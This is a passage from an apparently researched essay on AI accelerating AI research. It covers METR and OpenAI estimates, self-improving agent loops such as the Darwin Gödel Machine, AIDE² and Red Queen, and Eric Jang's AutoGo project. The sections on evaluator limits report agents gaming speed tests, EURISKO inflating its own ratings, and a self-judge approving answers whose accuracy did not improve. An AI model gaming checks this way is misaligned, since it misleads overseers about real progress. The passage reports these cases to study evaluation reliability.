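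METR's guess that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is nonetheless confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

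AECI measures finished models, so anything that improves a model raises it. It cannot show whether a gain came from researchers choosing better experiments, writing code faster or running more trials.

#### How much of it could be taste

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the doubled pace to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats overall progress as the product of training compute and the compute-saving methods that researchers discover. If training compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Discovering them takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.

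Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. For the same reason, a constant tenfold boost would not sustain the new speed for long, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

A tenfold rise in labour need not involve any improvement in taste. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day outside, which would let someone with unchanged judgement think longer and test ideas sooner. Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to isolate the part of the rise that comes from coding. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so output rises by less than that. If code had a weight of 0.4 in a researcher's output, eight times the code would mean 8^0.4, or about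 2.3 times the output. Kwa tried several standard economic models and found more than a twofold increase in all of them, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

It would be wrong to subtract Kwa's figure from Cotra's and call the remainder taste. Kwa's is a minimum for an earlier quarter, and Cotra's depends on how much labour and computing each contribute. Computing may also have grown. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but the computing that researchers use for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

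software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Doubling software progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if only labour grew, or twice as much of both if experiment compute grew in proportion. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas ready to test would have a strong incentive to give them more processors, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

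The same formula gives a rough estimate of what better choices could add. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to Anthropic's own research, software progress would speed up by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45, with no change in labour or hardware. That gain is large enough to matter beside METR's estimate. But the calculation assumes that TasteVal's short, well-scored problems are typical and that people would otherwise have chosen as well as the best experts on each task.

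There is also evidence against carrying the figure over. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR's measures consist largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check, which is what recent training methods reward. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they kept following approaches that had plainly failed and did not use feedback to start again. This is nearly the opposite of TasteVal's result. One likely reason is that the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle each question, whereas on TasteVal researchers can see from a validation score when an idea has failed.

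### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, tracks how much the company's staff use agents, how its researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how its models score on an internal version of the Epoch index. It estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

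Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed on 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

The doubling from March to October measures delegation. A person had already decided that each task was worth doing, so an agent could complete all of them without choosing an experiment. Watching a training run takes some judgement, because the agent has to notice that something is going wrong, but that judgement comes after the decision to start the run. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The rise would understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work, as they probably do when they trust them more, and overstate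 it if they learned what agents are good at and handed over more of that work.

Counting experiments has a similar problem, because a researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. A rising count could therefore accompany better or worse choices. To find out which, a laboratory could randomly assign some projects to people and others to a model, give both the same coding agent and processors, and compare their progress per hour of computing. This would apply TasteVal's design to the laboratory's own research. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the gains persist on problems whose answers are used to train the next model.

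## Agents that rewrite their own code, and the limit set by the evaluator

Smaller experiments can show more directly than commercial model releases how much each version of a system helps to build the next. In these experiments, an AI agent edits its own program, each new version is scored on a set of tasks, and researchers can rerun the loop with one part changed. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the surrounding code that contains the prompts, tools, memory and search rules. In most of these experiments, the language model stays fixed and the agent edits only the harness.

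An edit can make an agent better at its tasks without making it better at producing the next edit. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term *recursive gain* for progress that lets a successor make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Compounding requires recursive gain in successive generations.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the *swap test*, a direct check of whether an agent has become better at improving programs. Researchers give an early version and a late version of the agent the same starting program and the same budget, let each improve it, and compare the two results on fresh tasks. If, for example, the early version raises the program's score from 40 to 50 per cent and the late version raises it from 40 to 55, the late version is the better improver. The late version's own task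 score can't show this, because an improvement procedure that never changed could also have produced a high-scoring agent.

### Autoresearch: a training script as a game

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, perhaps the simplest loop of this kind. Turing Post (2026) describes an agent that starts with a working script for training a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains a model for exactly five minutes, and measures how many bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on. Fewer bits mean better prediction. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

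With a fixed metric and time limit, research resembles a board game. The script is the position, an edit is a move, and a computer can score any outcome without human judgement, as it can in Go under Tromp-Taylor rules. Karpathy still chooses the metric, the budget and the initial research programme, so he now designs the loop that tunes the experiment instead of tuning it himself.

A five-minute run favours edits that help early in training, and some of these will do nothing for a run that lasts weeks. The scores are also noisy. Of 100 edits that have no real effect, the luckiest will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will keep it.

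The loop also cannot produce recursive gains, because it improves the script but not the agent. By the five-hundredth edit, the agent has a longer record to consult but is otherwise unchanged. In Ji and Ding's logs of a similar loop, which used full training runs instead of five-minute ones, the gains shrank sharply as the project went on.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never available for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding problems.

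Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round adds a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on ten coding tasks, and tests the more promising copies on up to 200.
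5. Any copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The last step plays the same role as the exploration bonus in tree search. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and autoresearch's rule would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent could view files by line, replace exact strings instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose among them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits, and OpenAI's o3-mini powered the agents during the Polyglot tests.

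| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

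The first agent's Polyglot score hardly changed between the 50 tasks and the full benchmark, but the best agent's fell from 38.0 to 30.7. The search had picked the best agent using those 50 tasks, so some of its lead came from luck or from fitting those particular problems. Most of the gain remained on the full benchmark, and it also carried over to other language models and, less evenly, to the other benchmark. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

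These transfer tests measure how well agents code, not how well they improve agents. To test the latter, Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the first agent wrote every edit, so the improver never got better. The control's gains quickly tapered off after the early rounds, while the full system kept improving. This is some of the best published evidence that better agents can be better improvers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count such a control as proof by itself, because it compares two whole histories. A lucky early edit changes everything that follows, so a higher final score could come from luck rather than a better improver.

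The system also relies on an assumption, stated by Zhang and colleagues, that skill on coding benchmarks reflects skill at self-improvement. The two skills should overlap, because adding a feature to a program is a coding task. But a benchmark supplies the problem, whereas an agent improving itself must also decide which feature is worth adding, and that depends on something closer to research taste.

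Later research suggests that the two skills do not always go together. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, note that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts what its descendants achieve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best current agent. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore ranks each agent by the pooled success rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 45 of 100 tests and its two offspring pass 40 and 35, while agent B passes 30 and its offspring pass 60 and 55. A has the better score, but the pooled rates are 40 per cent for A and 48 for B, so the search builds on B. The pooled rate serves as a value function, estimating how well an agent's line of descent will perform.

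The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the modifications into one editable program. The system can then also improve its procedure for making improvements, and the quality of that procedure need not depend on coding skill alone.

### AIDE²: seven improvements in eight days

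The company Weco applied the idea to research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system called AIDE². In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a metric, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum on language-model use and experiments. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent never saw. The agent's grade is its average score over many tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version replaces the best one only if it gets a higher grade.

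One run lasted eight days without human intervention and tried 99 rewrites. Seven succeeded, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years engineering, had a grade of 0.749.

Some of these rewrites are familiar research habits. The first agent always built on its best solution, as AIRA-dojo does. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from conservative edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also summarises its history instead of rereading it all, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.

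Chance alone would have produced several of the seven accepted rewrites. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the second would beat the first half the time, the third would beat both earlier ones a third of the time, and so on, for an average of about four new records. Two further runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and the main evidence is the tests on new benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the training tasks. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last two rewrites did not help everywhere.

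The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and this timing shows no sign of acceleration. The research agent became better at research, but Weco's production agent wrote every rewrite and stayed the same throughout, so there was little reason to expect acceleration.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran a swap test, which they call the *ignition test*. They put the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent that had created it. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same program. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, which could mean that the improved agent was faster at improving the program. With three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues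 call the result inconclusive.

All of these runs, including the original one at 0.778, ended with similar grades. The agents may have been running into a limit on what any harness could achieve with that language model on those tasks. If so, only how quickly the grades rose, not where they ended, could have distinguished a good improver from a mediocre one.

### Why a fixed evaluator sets a ceiling

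A match between two Go players can reveal a difference in skill at any level short of perfect play, given enough games. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so two agents that solve all of them get the same score even if one is much better. Improvement then stops because the scores give no basis for choosing which agent to keep.

An evaluator can become too imprecise to guide improvement well before agents reach a perfect score. Distinguishing an agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks from one that solves 20 per cent, with a gap of two standard errors, takes about 18 tasks, while distinguishing 92 per cent from 90 per cent takes about 1,600, if the two agents' successes are independent. An evaluator with enough tasks for the first round may therefore have far too few for the tenth, and a loop that keeps using it will accept lucky edits and reject useful ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments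 in which as many as 20.7 per cent of promotions under existing evaluation methods were false. A stricter statistical procedure reduced the figure to zero.

A second problem appears as real improvements become rarer. Suppose one edit in ten is a real improvement and one in a hundred raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The loop will accept ten real improvements for every exploit. If real improvements later fall to one edit in a thousand while exploits stay at one in a hundred, the loop will accept ten exploits for every real improvement.

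Around 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and rated its own problem-solving rules. According to Zhao Zhimin's overview for the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), one rule earned a near-maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two recent cases of misleading evaluations. In a self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, successive changes passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

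AIDE² limits gaming by showing the research agent one score while it works and using another to select agents in the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues looked for gaming in 38 cases in which agents wrote faster code for graphics processors. They counted a case as gaming when the speed-up appeared in the isolated test but mostly vanished when a real network was trained. The first agent gamed the test in 55 per cent of cases and the final one in 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for less gaming. So the loop does not have to make gaming worse.

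In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank evaluators from most to least reliable as formal proof checkers, tests that run the code, learned judges such as language models, and a model's own confidence. They observe that loops with stronger evaluators have improved more, though they describe this as a pattern in their reading, not a measured law. Loops that rely only on self-assessment mostly repeat themselves. In one experiment they cite, models criticised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback, and new information per round fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check at the third round restored progress.

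The same survey describes one loop that detected the problem itself. A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks adjusting the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model, with no person involved. Partway through, its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on an outside leaderboard stayed flat. The system began to treat a high internal score as a warning, which it could do only because it had the outside results for comparison. It finished eighth out of about 4,000 entries.

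### The Red Queen method: an evaluator that changes

In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, explain that no agent can improve beyond what its test can detect, because the test determines what counts as progress. They try to raise this limit by improving the evaluator together with the agent. The method is named after a 1973 theory in evolutionary biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The theory takes its name from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who runs to stay in the same place.

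The system keeps an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but each entry contains agents that do tasks and agents that evaluate them, such as a programmer and a code reviewer. The search runs in periods called *epochs*:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every agent, so scores within the epoch are comparable.
2. Meanwhile the search also produces rival evaluators. It scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded.
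3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

Rescoring could use up the budget if the evaluator changed often, so Iacob and colleagues space the replacements further and further apart. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, rescoring everything each time takes less than twice the total number of evaluations. If everything were rescored after every evaluation, the amount of rescoring would grow with the square of that total.

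The changing evaluator resembles the opponent in self-play, which also gets tougher as the learner improves. A tougher Go opponent makes winning harder, but no change in the opponent alters what counts as success, because the rules determine who has won. A reviewer that changes its standards does alter what counts as success, so the fixed anchor takes the place of the rules.

The table compares the search with a version that keeps its evaluator fixed. Both can rewrite their own code.

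| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen, best agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, coding tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers accepted by four AI reviewers, average | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE result is the most direct evidence of the limit set by the evaluator. The two searches performed about equally at the same cost, but after that only the Red Queen search found a better programmer. The search with the fixed evaluator stalled with a quarter of the tasks unsolved because its tests no longer showed which variants to pursue. The reviewer's verdicts gave the Red Queen search another signal. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran at low reasoning effort, and with the new harness it nearly matched the 83.0 per cent it had scored at high effort in an ordinary one.

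Results are harder to interpret on tasks without an objective test. The best paper-writing agent used about five times the search budget of its rival, although another agent had 38.8 per cent of its papers accepted on roughly the same budget as the rival. One of the four reviewers accepted 5 per cent of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86 per cent. The Red Queen search itself produced one of the reviewers, and no human reviewed any of the papers. On proofs, the Red Queen agent did no better than its rival at a comparable budget and pulled ahead only later, at about four times the budget. It scored 4.33 against 4.07 for a human-designed proof-writing system, but 4.03 against 4.08 when Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel. The uncertainty on each average is about 0.4, so the second comparison is a tie and the first may be one too.

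#### How far the evaluator can drift

The anchor limits drift in a way that Iacob and colleagues can state exactly. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose each estimate of *Q* is within η of the truth. Choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate then guarantees

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η.

If the estimated scores are within three points of the true scores, a replacement can be at most six points worse than the evaluator it replaces. If the system scores every candidate on the whole anchor, the estimation error η is zero and each replacement scores higher on those examples than the evaluator before it.

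The guarantee covers only examples in the anchor, which for the paper reviewers consisted of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search did well on these papers but accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. An agent trained to score well with that reviewer would have been learning to exploit its leniency.

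Iacob and colleagues corrected this with an adversarial rule. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that its predecessor accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and machine-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions. But the rule counts every paper in the pool as a mistake, even if it deserved acceptance. The new reviewer was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient one. It also accepted 32 per cent of papers in a set where people had accepted half, a harshness that people judged to be an improvement.

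The evaluator and agent may also share blind spots. They run on the same kind of language model, and 83 per cent of the accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run altered parts that both used. Iacob and colleagues count this shared code as an advantage, since one edit can improve two agents. But shared weaknesses may go unnoticed, as they did in Go programs that trained only against copies of themselves until the ring attack exposed them. A grader that makes the same error as the prover will pass the flawed proof, and only a human-graded example containing that error can expose it.

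A changing evaluator also makes compounding harder to measure. Scores for the paper writer and the prover are comparable only within one epoch, so researchers cannot use them to see whether gains are growing across epochs. Iacob and colleagues judge those agents afterwards with outside graders. Both of their searches let agents rewrite themselves, so the comparison shows what a changing evaluator adds, not whether later agents were better at making improvements. According to the Cambridge account, the work is preliminary and only longer searches can show how far it will scale.

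### How many loops anyone has tested for acceleration

Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies of self-improving systems in full, of which 90 described their system as recursive self-improvement. The table shows how often those 90 reported the evidence needed to support different claims.

| Evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation of the final system beyond the development tasks | 90% |
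| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| Two or more complete reruns of the loop, with an independent check | 22% |

Of the 114 studies, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better. Of these, 23 included some related comparison, which usually favoured the new procedure. Only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget, and even that tests for only a single recursive gain. Showing compounding would require several such tests in sequence, with the improver's advantage growing each time.

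Other surveys reach compatible conclusions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study yet establishes reliably accelerating improvement. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, find that robots can improve both their behaviour and their learning procedures, but that no study of robots has isolated a gain due to recursion. The necessary controls take more time and equipment than in software, because robots wear out and each trial takes real time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes loops in which an inherited change only controls the next round from those in which it also produces better successors. It lists AIDE²'s advantage as an improver among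 the unresolved cases.

A newer system, *RSI-Env* (2026), lets an agent train its own language model as well as edit its harness. In one case study, an agent raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82.0 to 85.0 per cent by editing its harness. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples, and a model trained on them reached 88.0 per cent. The second gain built on the first, but two equal gains are too few to show a trend, and the case study does not report what score the original agent would have reached if it had written the examples. Elsewhere in the project, stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results, and gains on the target test sometimes came with losses on others.

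Much of the gap in the evidence exists because these tests take so many steps. AIDE²'s ignition test took 300 outer steps, three times as many as the eight-day run it was checking, and its results were still too noisy to show which of two agents was the better improver. Halving the uncertainty for this one pair would take about four times as many runs, or 1,200 steps.

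## A 2026 Go project run with coding agents: no fixed objective, changing rules

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with AI coding agents writing code and running experiments. The project has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a Go program searches, plays against itself and trains on the results. In the outer loop, agents change how the program trains and measure whether the change helped. The inner loop has exact rules and a fixed objective. Counting the program's wins provides a final check on the outer loop, but the agents have no rule for deciding which question to study next or when to abandon one.

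People who doubt that research can work like expert iteration usually start by arguing that research has no fixed objective and that its rules change during the work.

### An experiment as a standard move

In the essay *As Rocks May Think*, Jang (2026) describes a command that makes an experiment a standard action, much as placing a stone is in Go. Jang writes a request in plain English, and the agent carries out four steps:

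1. It creates a folder named after the date and subject of the experiment.
2. It writes the experiment as a single Python script and runs it.
3. It saves the data and figures in formats that later scripts can load.
4. It writes a report with its conclusions, including what remains unknown.

In one request, Jang asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to run ten experiments in a row on a network with 10 million parameters, using at most 10^15 arithmetic operations for each. After every result, Claude had to review the earlier experiments before choosing the next change. The reports carried information from one experiment to the next, but Claude's weights did not change, so, as in Foster and colleagues' system, no apprentice learned from the results.

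Older tuning systems, such as Google's Vizier, search options that a person has listed in advance. A coding agent can also rewrite the program, and propose and test explanations for surprising results.

Jang's log lists about 227 experiments, with a six-week gap in February and March while he was travelling. It has 17 entries for 15 January alone, most about tree search settings. The company Prime Intellect gave the project a $10,000 grant.

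The program is called AutoGo. In its public code repository, Jang explains that the aim is more to study how to automate the researcher than to master Go. Go suits this purpose because games take little compute to generate, results come quickly, and training a network to predict moves resembles training a language model to predict words.

### How strong the Go program became

Tutorial slides by Jang compare the processor time that went into several Go programs.

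| Program | Year | Processor-hours (GPU or TPU) | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 464,000 | random play |
| KataGo | 2020 | 12,000 | random play |
| AutoGo | 2026 | 3,000 (preliminary) | a network trained on KataGo's data |

The last row is not comparable with the others. AutoGo's network had learned from KataGo's data before its main self-play runs, and newer processors do more work in an hour than those that trained KataGo. Much of the apparent reduction in processor time therefore comes from earlier research and better hardware.

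According to the slides, AutoGo won 80 of 104 games against a KataGo network on the full-size board. That is 77 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo. The slides name the network but do not give the amount of search either program used, and KataGo's strength depends heavily on search.

In the repository, Jang describes the best model more modestly, writing that it "plays OK" but does not properly understand life and death, meaning whether a group of stones can escape capture. He blames the Tromp-Taylor scoring used in training, which still counts doomed stones. The same scoring let Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo by passing. So a program can win most of its games against a strong opponent and still misunderstand a basic part of Go.

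The self-play loop also levelled off, with one version stuck at a win rate of 34.3 per cent, according to Jang's chart of the experiments. The next version trained on the search's visit counts in more detail and weakened a penalty on large weights. It passed 50 per cent and peaked near 64 per cent, a gain of about 210 Elo if the opponent was the same. A change from the outer loop ended a plateau that more self-play had not. The two loops are supposed to work together this way, but this does not show that the outer loop was getting better at finding such changes.

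### What the agents did well and what they left to Jang

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang said that he had mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were very good at tuning. An agent might notice a weak training signal in one layer and rewrite that layer, or invent a new way to vary the training data. With a fixed dataset and time budget, this could improve a network's predictions considerably. The agents were also excellent at running experiments. Jang could describe the two axes of a chart, and an agent would do the experiments needed to draw it, write a report and suggest possible explanations for the result.

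The agents were much worse at choosing the next experiment within a line of work. They did not seem able to step back, ask what was holding the project up, and conclude that the whole line of work made no sense.

Jang's own example is a method for reusing old positions. The network normally trains on games it has just played. This method instead searches stored positions again with the current network and trains on the new results, which keeps the processors busy because they don't have to wait for new games. But many stored positions would never arise in the current network's games, so the network uses capacity learning about them. The experiments in April improved the program's play as White but made its play as Black erratic. After several experiments, Jang decided the method was probably not worth pursuing and moved to a different line of research.

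Bugs posed a similar problem. Early in January, an opponent making random moves as White sometimes beat the program. The software was ending games too early, and White was benefiting from komi, the points White receives for moving second. Someone who saw only the results could have concluded that the training method had failed. Jang said he often had to notice such faults himself and ask Claude the right question before Claude could find the answer. Patel compared this with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that strong belief in an idea helps a researcher persist when the real problem is a bug.

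It takes a sense of what the result should have been to avoid giving up on a good idea because of a bug or persisting with a bad one. TasteVal found the slowest progress on this skill.

Jang's chart sorts the work into 42 groups of experiments, of which he labels 21 as having worked, 19 as mixed and 2 as failures. All four groups about processing speed worked, and one of them made game generation about four times as fast by evaluating positions in batches. Speed is easy to measure, so an agent can tell immediately whether a change helped. All three groups that investigated odd evaluation results were mixed, as were three of the four about reusing old positions. The chart doesn't record who proposed each experiment, so the pattern is only suggestive.

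These observations date from early 2026. Later models did much better on TasteVal, and Jang said that the next class of models might not have these weaknesses. But TasteVal gives each researcher a goal and a score, while the agents in Jang's project needed to notice when a line of work no longer served the goal.

Jang has posted errata for the interview on his website, and at least two figures in the interview need correcting. He says KataGo reduced computation 40-fold, but its developer reported about 50-fold. Jang also dates two papers on scaling laws to 2018, but they appeared in 2020 and 2022.

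### The objection that research has no fixed objective

Patel used those papers as an example. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) presented the best-known early set for language models, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) revised it. The formulas gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. Patel argued that in 2015 no automated procedure could easily have distinguished the scaling-laws paper from another random plot.

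Delay is part of the problem. A Go program's value function learns from millions of finished games, and each result arrives soon after the moves that led to it. The importance of scaling laws became clear only after companies had trained much larger models, which took years and happened only once. An evaluator in 2015 would have had to predict this from a chart.

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue more generally in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps leading to an ambitious result often do not resemble it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers. Someone in the nineteenth century who judged inventions by their similarity to a computer would have rejected the vacuum tube.

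Their evidence includes an experiment they published in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where many paths led close to the goal but ended at a wall. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal and succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. The other ignored the goal, rewarded robots for ending up where earlier robots had not, and succeeded in 39 of 40. The first version kept selecting robots stuck behind the nearest wall, because the way out initially led away from the goal.

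Novelty cannot always replace an objective, though. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering further away, and the method rarely succeeded. Research is similarly unbounded, so a loop that rewarded only new results could keep earning reward for useless ones indefinitely.

AlphaGo Zero pursued a fixed objective and did not get stuck in this way. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang attributes this to the program never starting from a success rate of zero. Even when both players are beginners, one of them wins, so the objective distinguishes better play from worse at every stage. In the maze, distance to the goal was misleading for most of the route. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether research gives useful signals throughout, like self-play, or misleading ones until late, like the maze. Tuning a network gives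 useful signals, but discovering that a new kind of network is worth building may not.

#### Win rate as an outer check

Jang's first suggestion is to let agents pursue whatever intermediate goals they like and use a game to check the final outcome. A strong Go program is hard to fake. Building one also probably requires something like deep learning, so a system rewarded only for winning could in principle have a reason to discover it without being asked.

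This gives the outer loop a fixed objective but does little to reduce the delay in feedback. Jang notes that deep learning took decades of work and that a committee would have called it a bad idea at every step. He doesn't know how to provide earlier feedback. He thinks research taste is partly a matter of starting from a version of the problem that is not hopelessly hard. A final win rate also doesn't reveal which of the 227 experiments contributed to it. AutoGo's errors about life and death show that the check catches only mistakes that the scoring rules and the chosen opponent can expose.

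#### Transfer from games to other research

Jang also expects skill to carry over from one kind of problem to another. DeepMind's researchers began with games and now build strong language models, and he assumes the experience helped. Automated researchers could likewise practise on problems that are quick to check, then move on to something like drug discovery. He suggests in the AutoGo repository that techniques for training Go networks faster will probably also help with language models and robots.

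Patel replied that experience can be a handicap. A couple of years earlier, people had blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older methods. Jang conceded that it was too soon to judge. One company's history has no control group, and other explanations are possible, such as Google's long investment in its own chips.

Researchers could test this directly by training an agent on Go experiments, then comparing its performance on unrelated problems with that of an agent without the training. Even a good result would only partly answer the objection, because every practice problem would come with a goal. The agent would learn to pursue goals well, but Patel's example is about recognising which result matters when nobody has stated the goal.

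#### Accurate prediction as the objective

The third idea is to reward agents for accurate predictions instead of for making the program stronger. An agent might predict the win rate after a change, or the shape of the scaling curve, and the prediction would then be tested on a fast game. This extends Greenblatt's proposal to train models on experimental outcomes. A failed experiment gives as clear a score as a successful one, so agents get feedback at every step.

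It also gives the best answer to Patel's example. A scaling law is a prediction that holds over a wide range of model sizes. An agent rewarded for forecasting results at sizes nobody had tried would have had a reason to look for one, whether or not anyone had recognised its importance.

But an agent can be accurate just by predicting dull things. If it chose its own experiments, it could run the same one repeatedly and forecast it almost perfectly, much as Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer earned its reward with useless theorems. Somebody would have to decide which questions are worth predicting, or build a measure of their importance into the reward. According to the objection, that decision is a large part of what a loop cannot do.

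#### Who changes the objective

Some past advances came with a new objective. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, give several examples. One is the image collection ImageNet and AlexNet, the neural network whose success on it drew attention to deep learning. Another is the pairing of checkable reasoning problems with the training methods behind today's reasoning models. In each case, the data and the method advanced together, after many dead ends. An optimiser working on the previous benchmark would not have been asked to create the next one.

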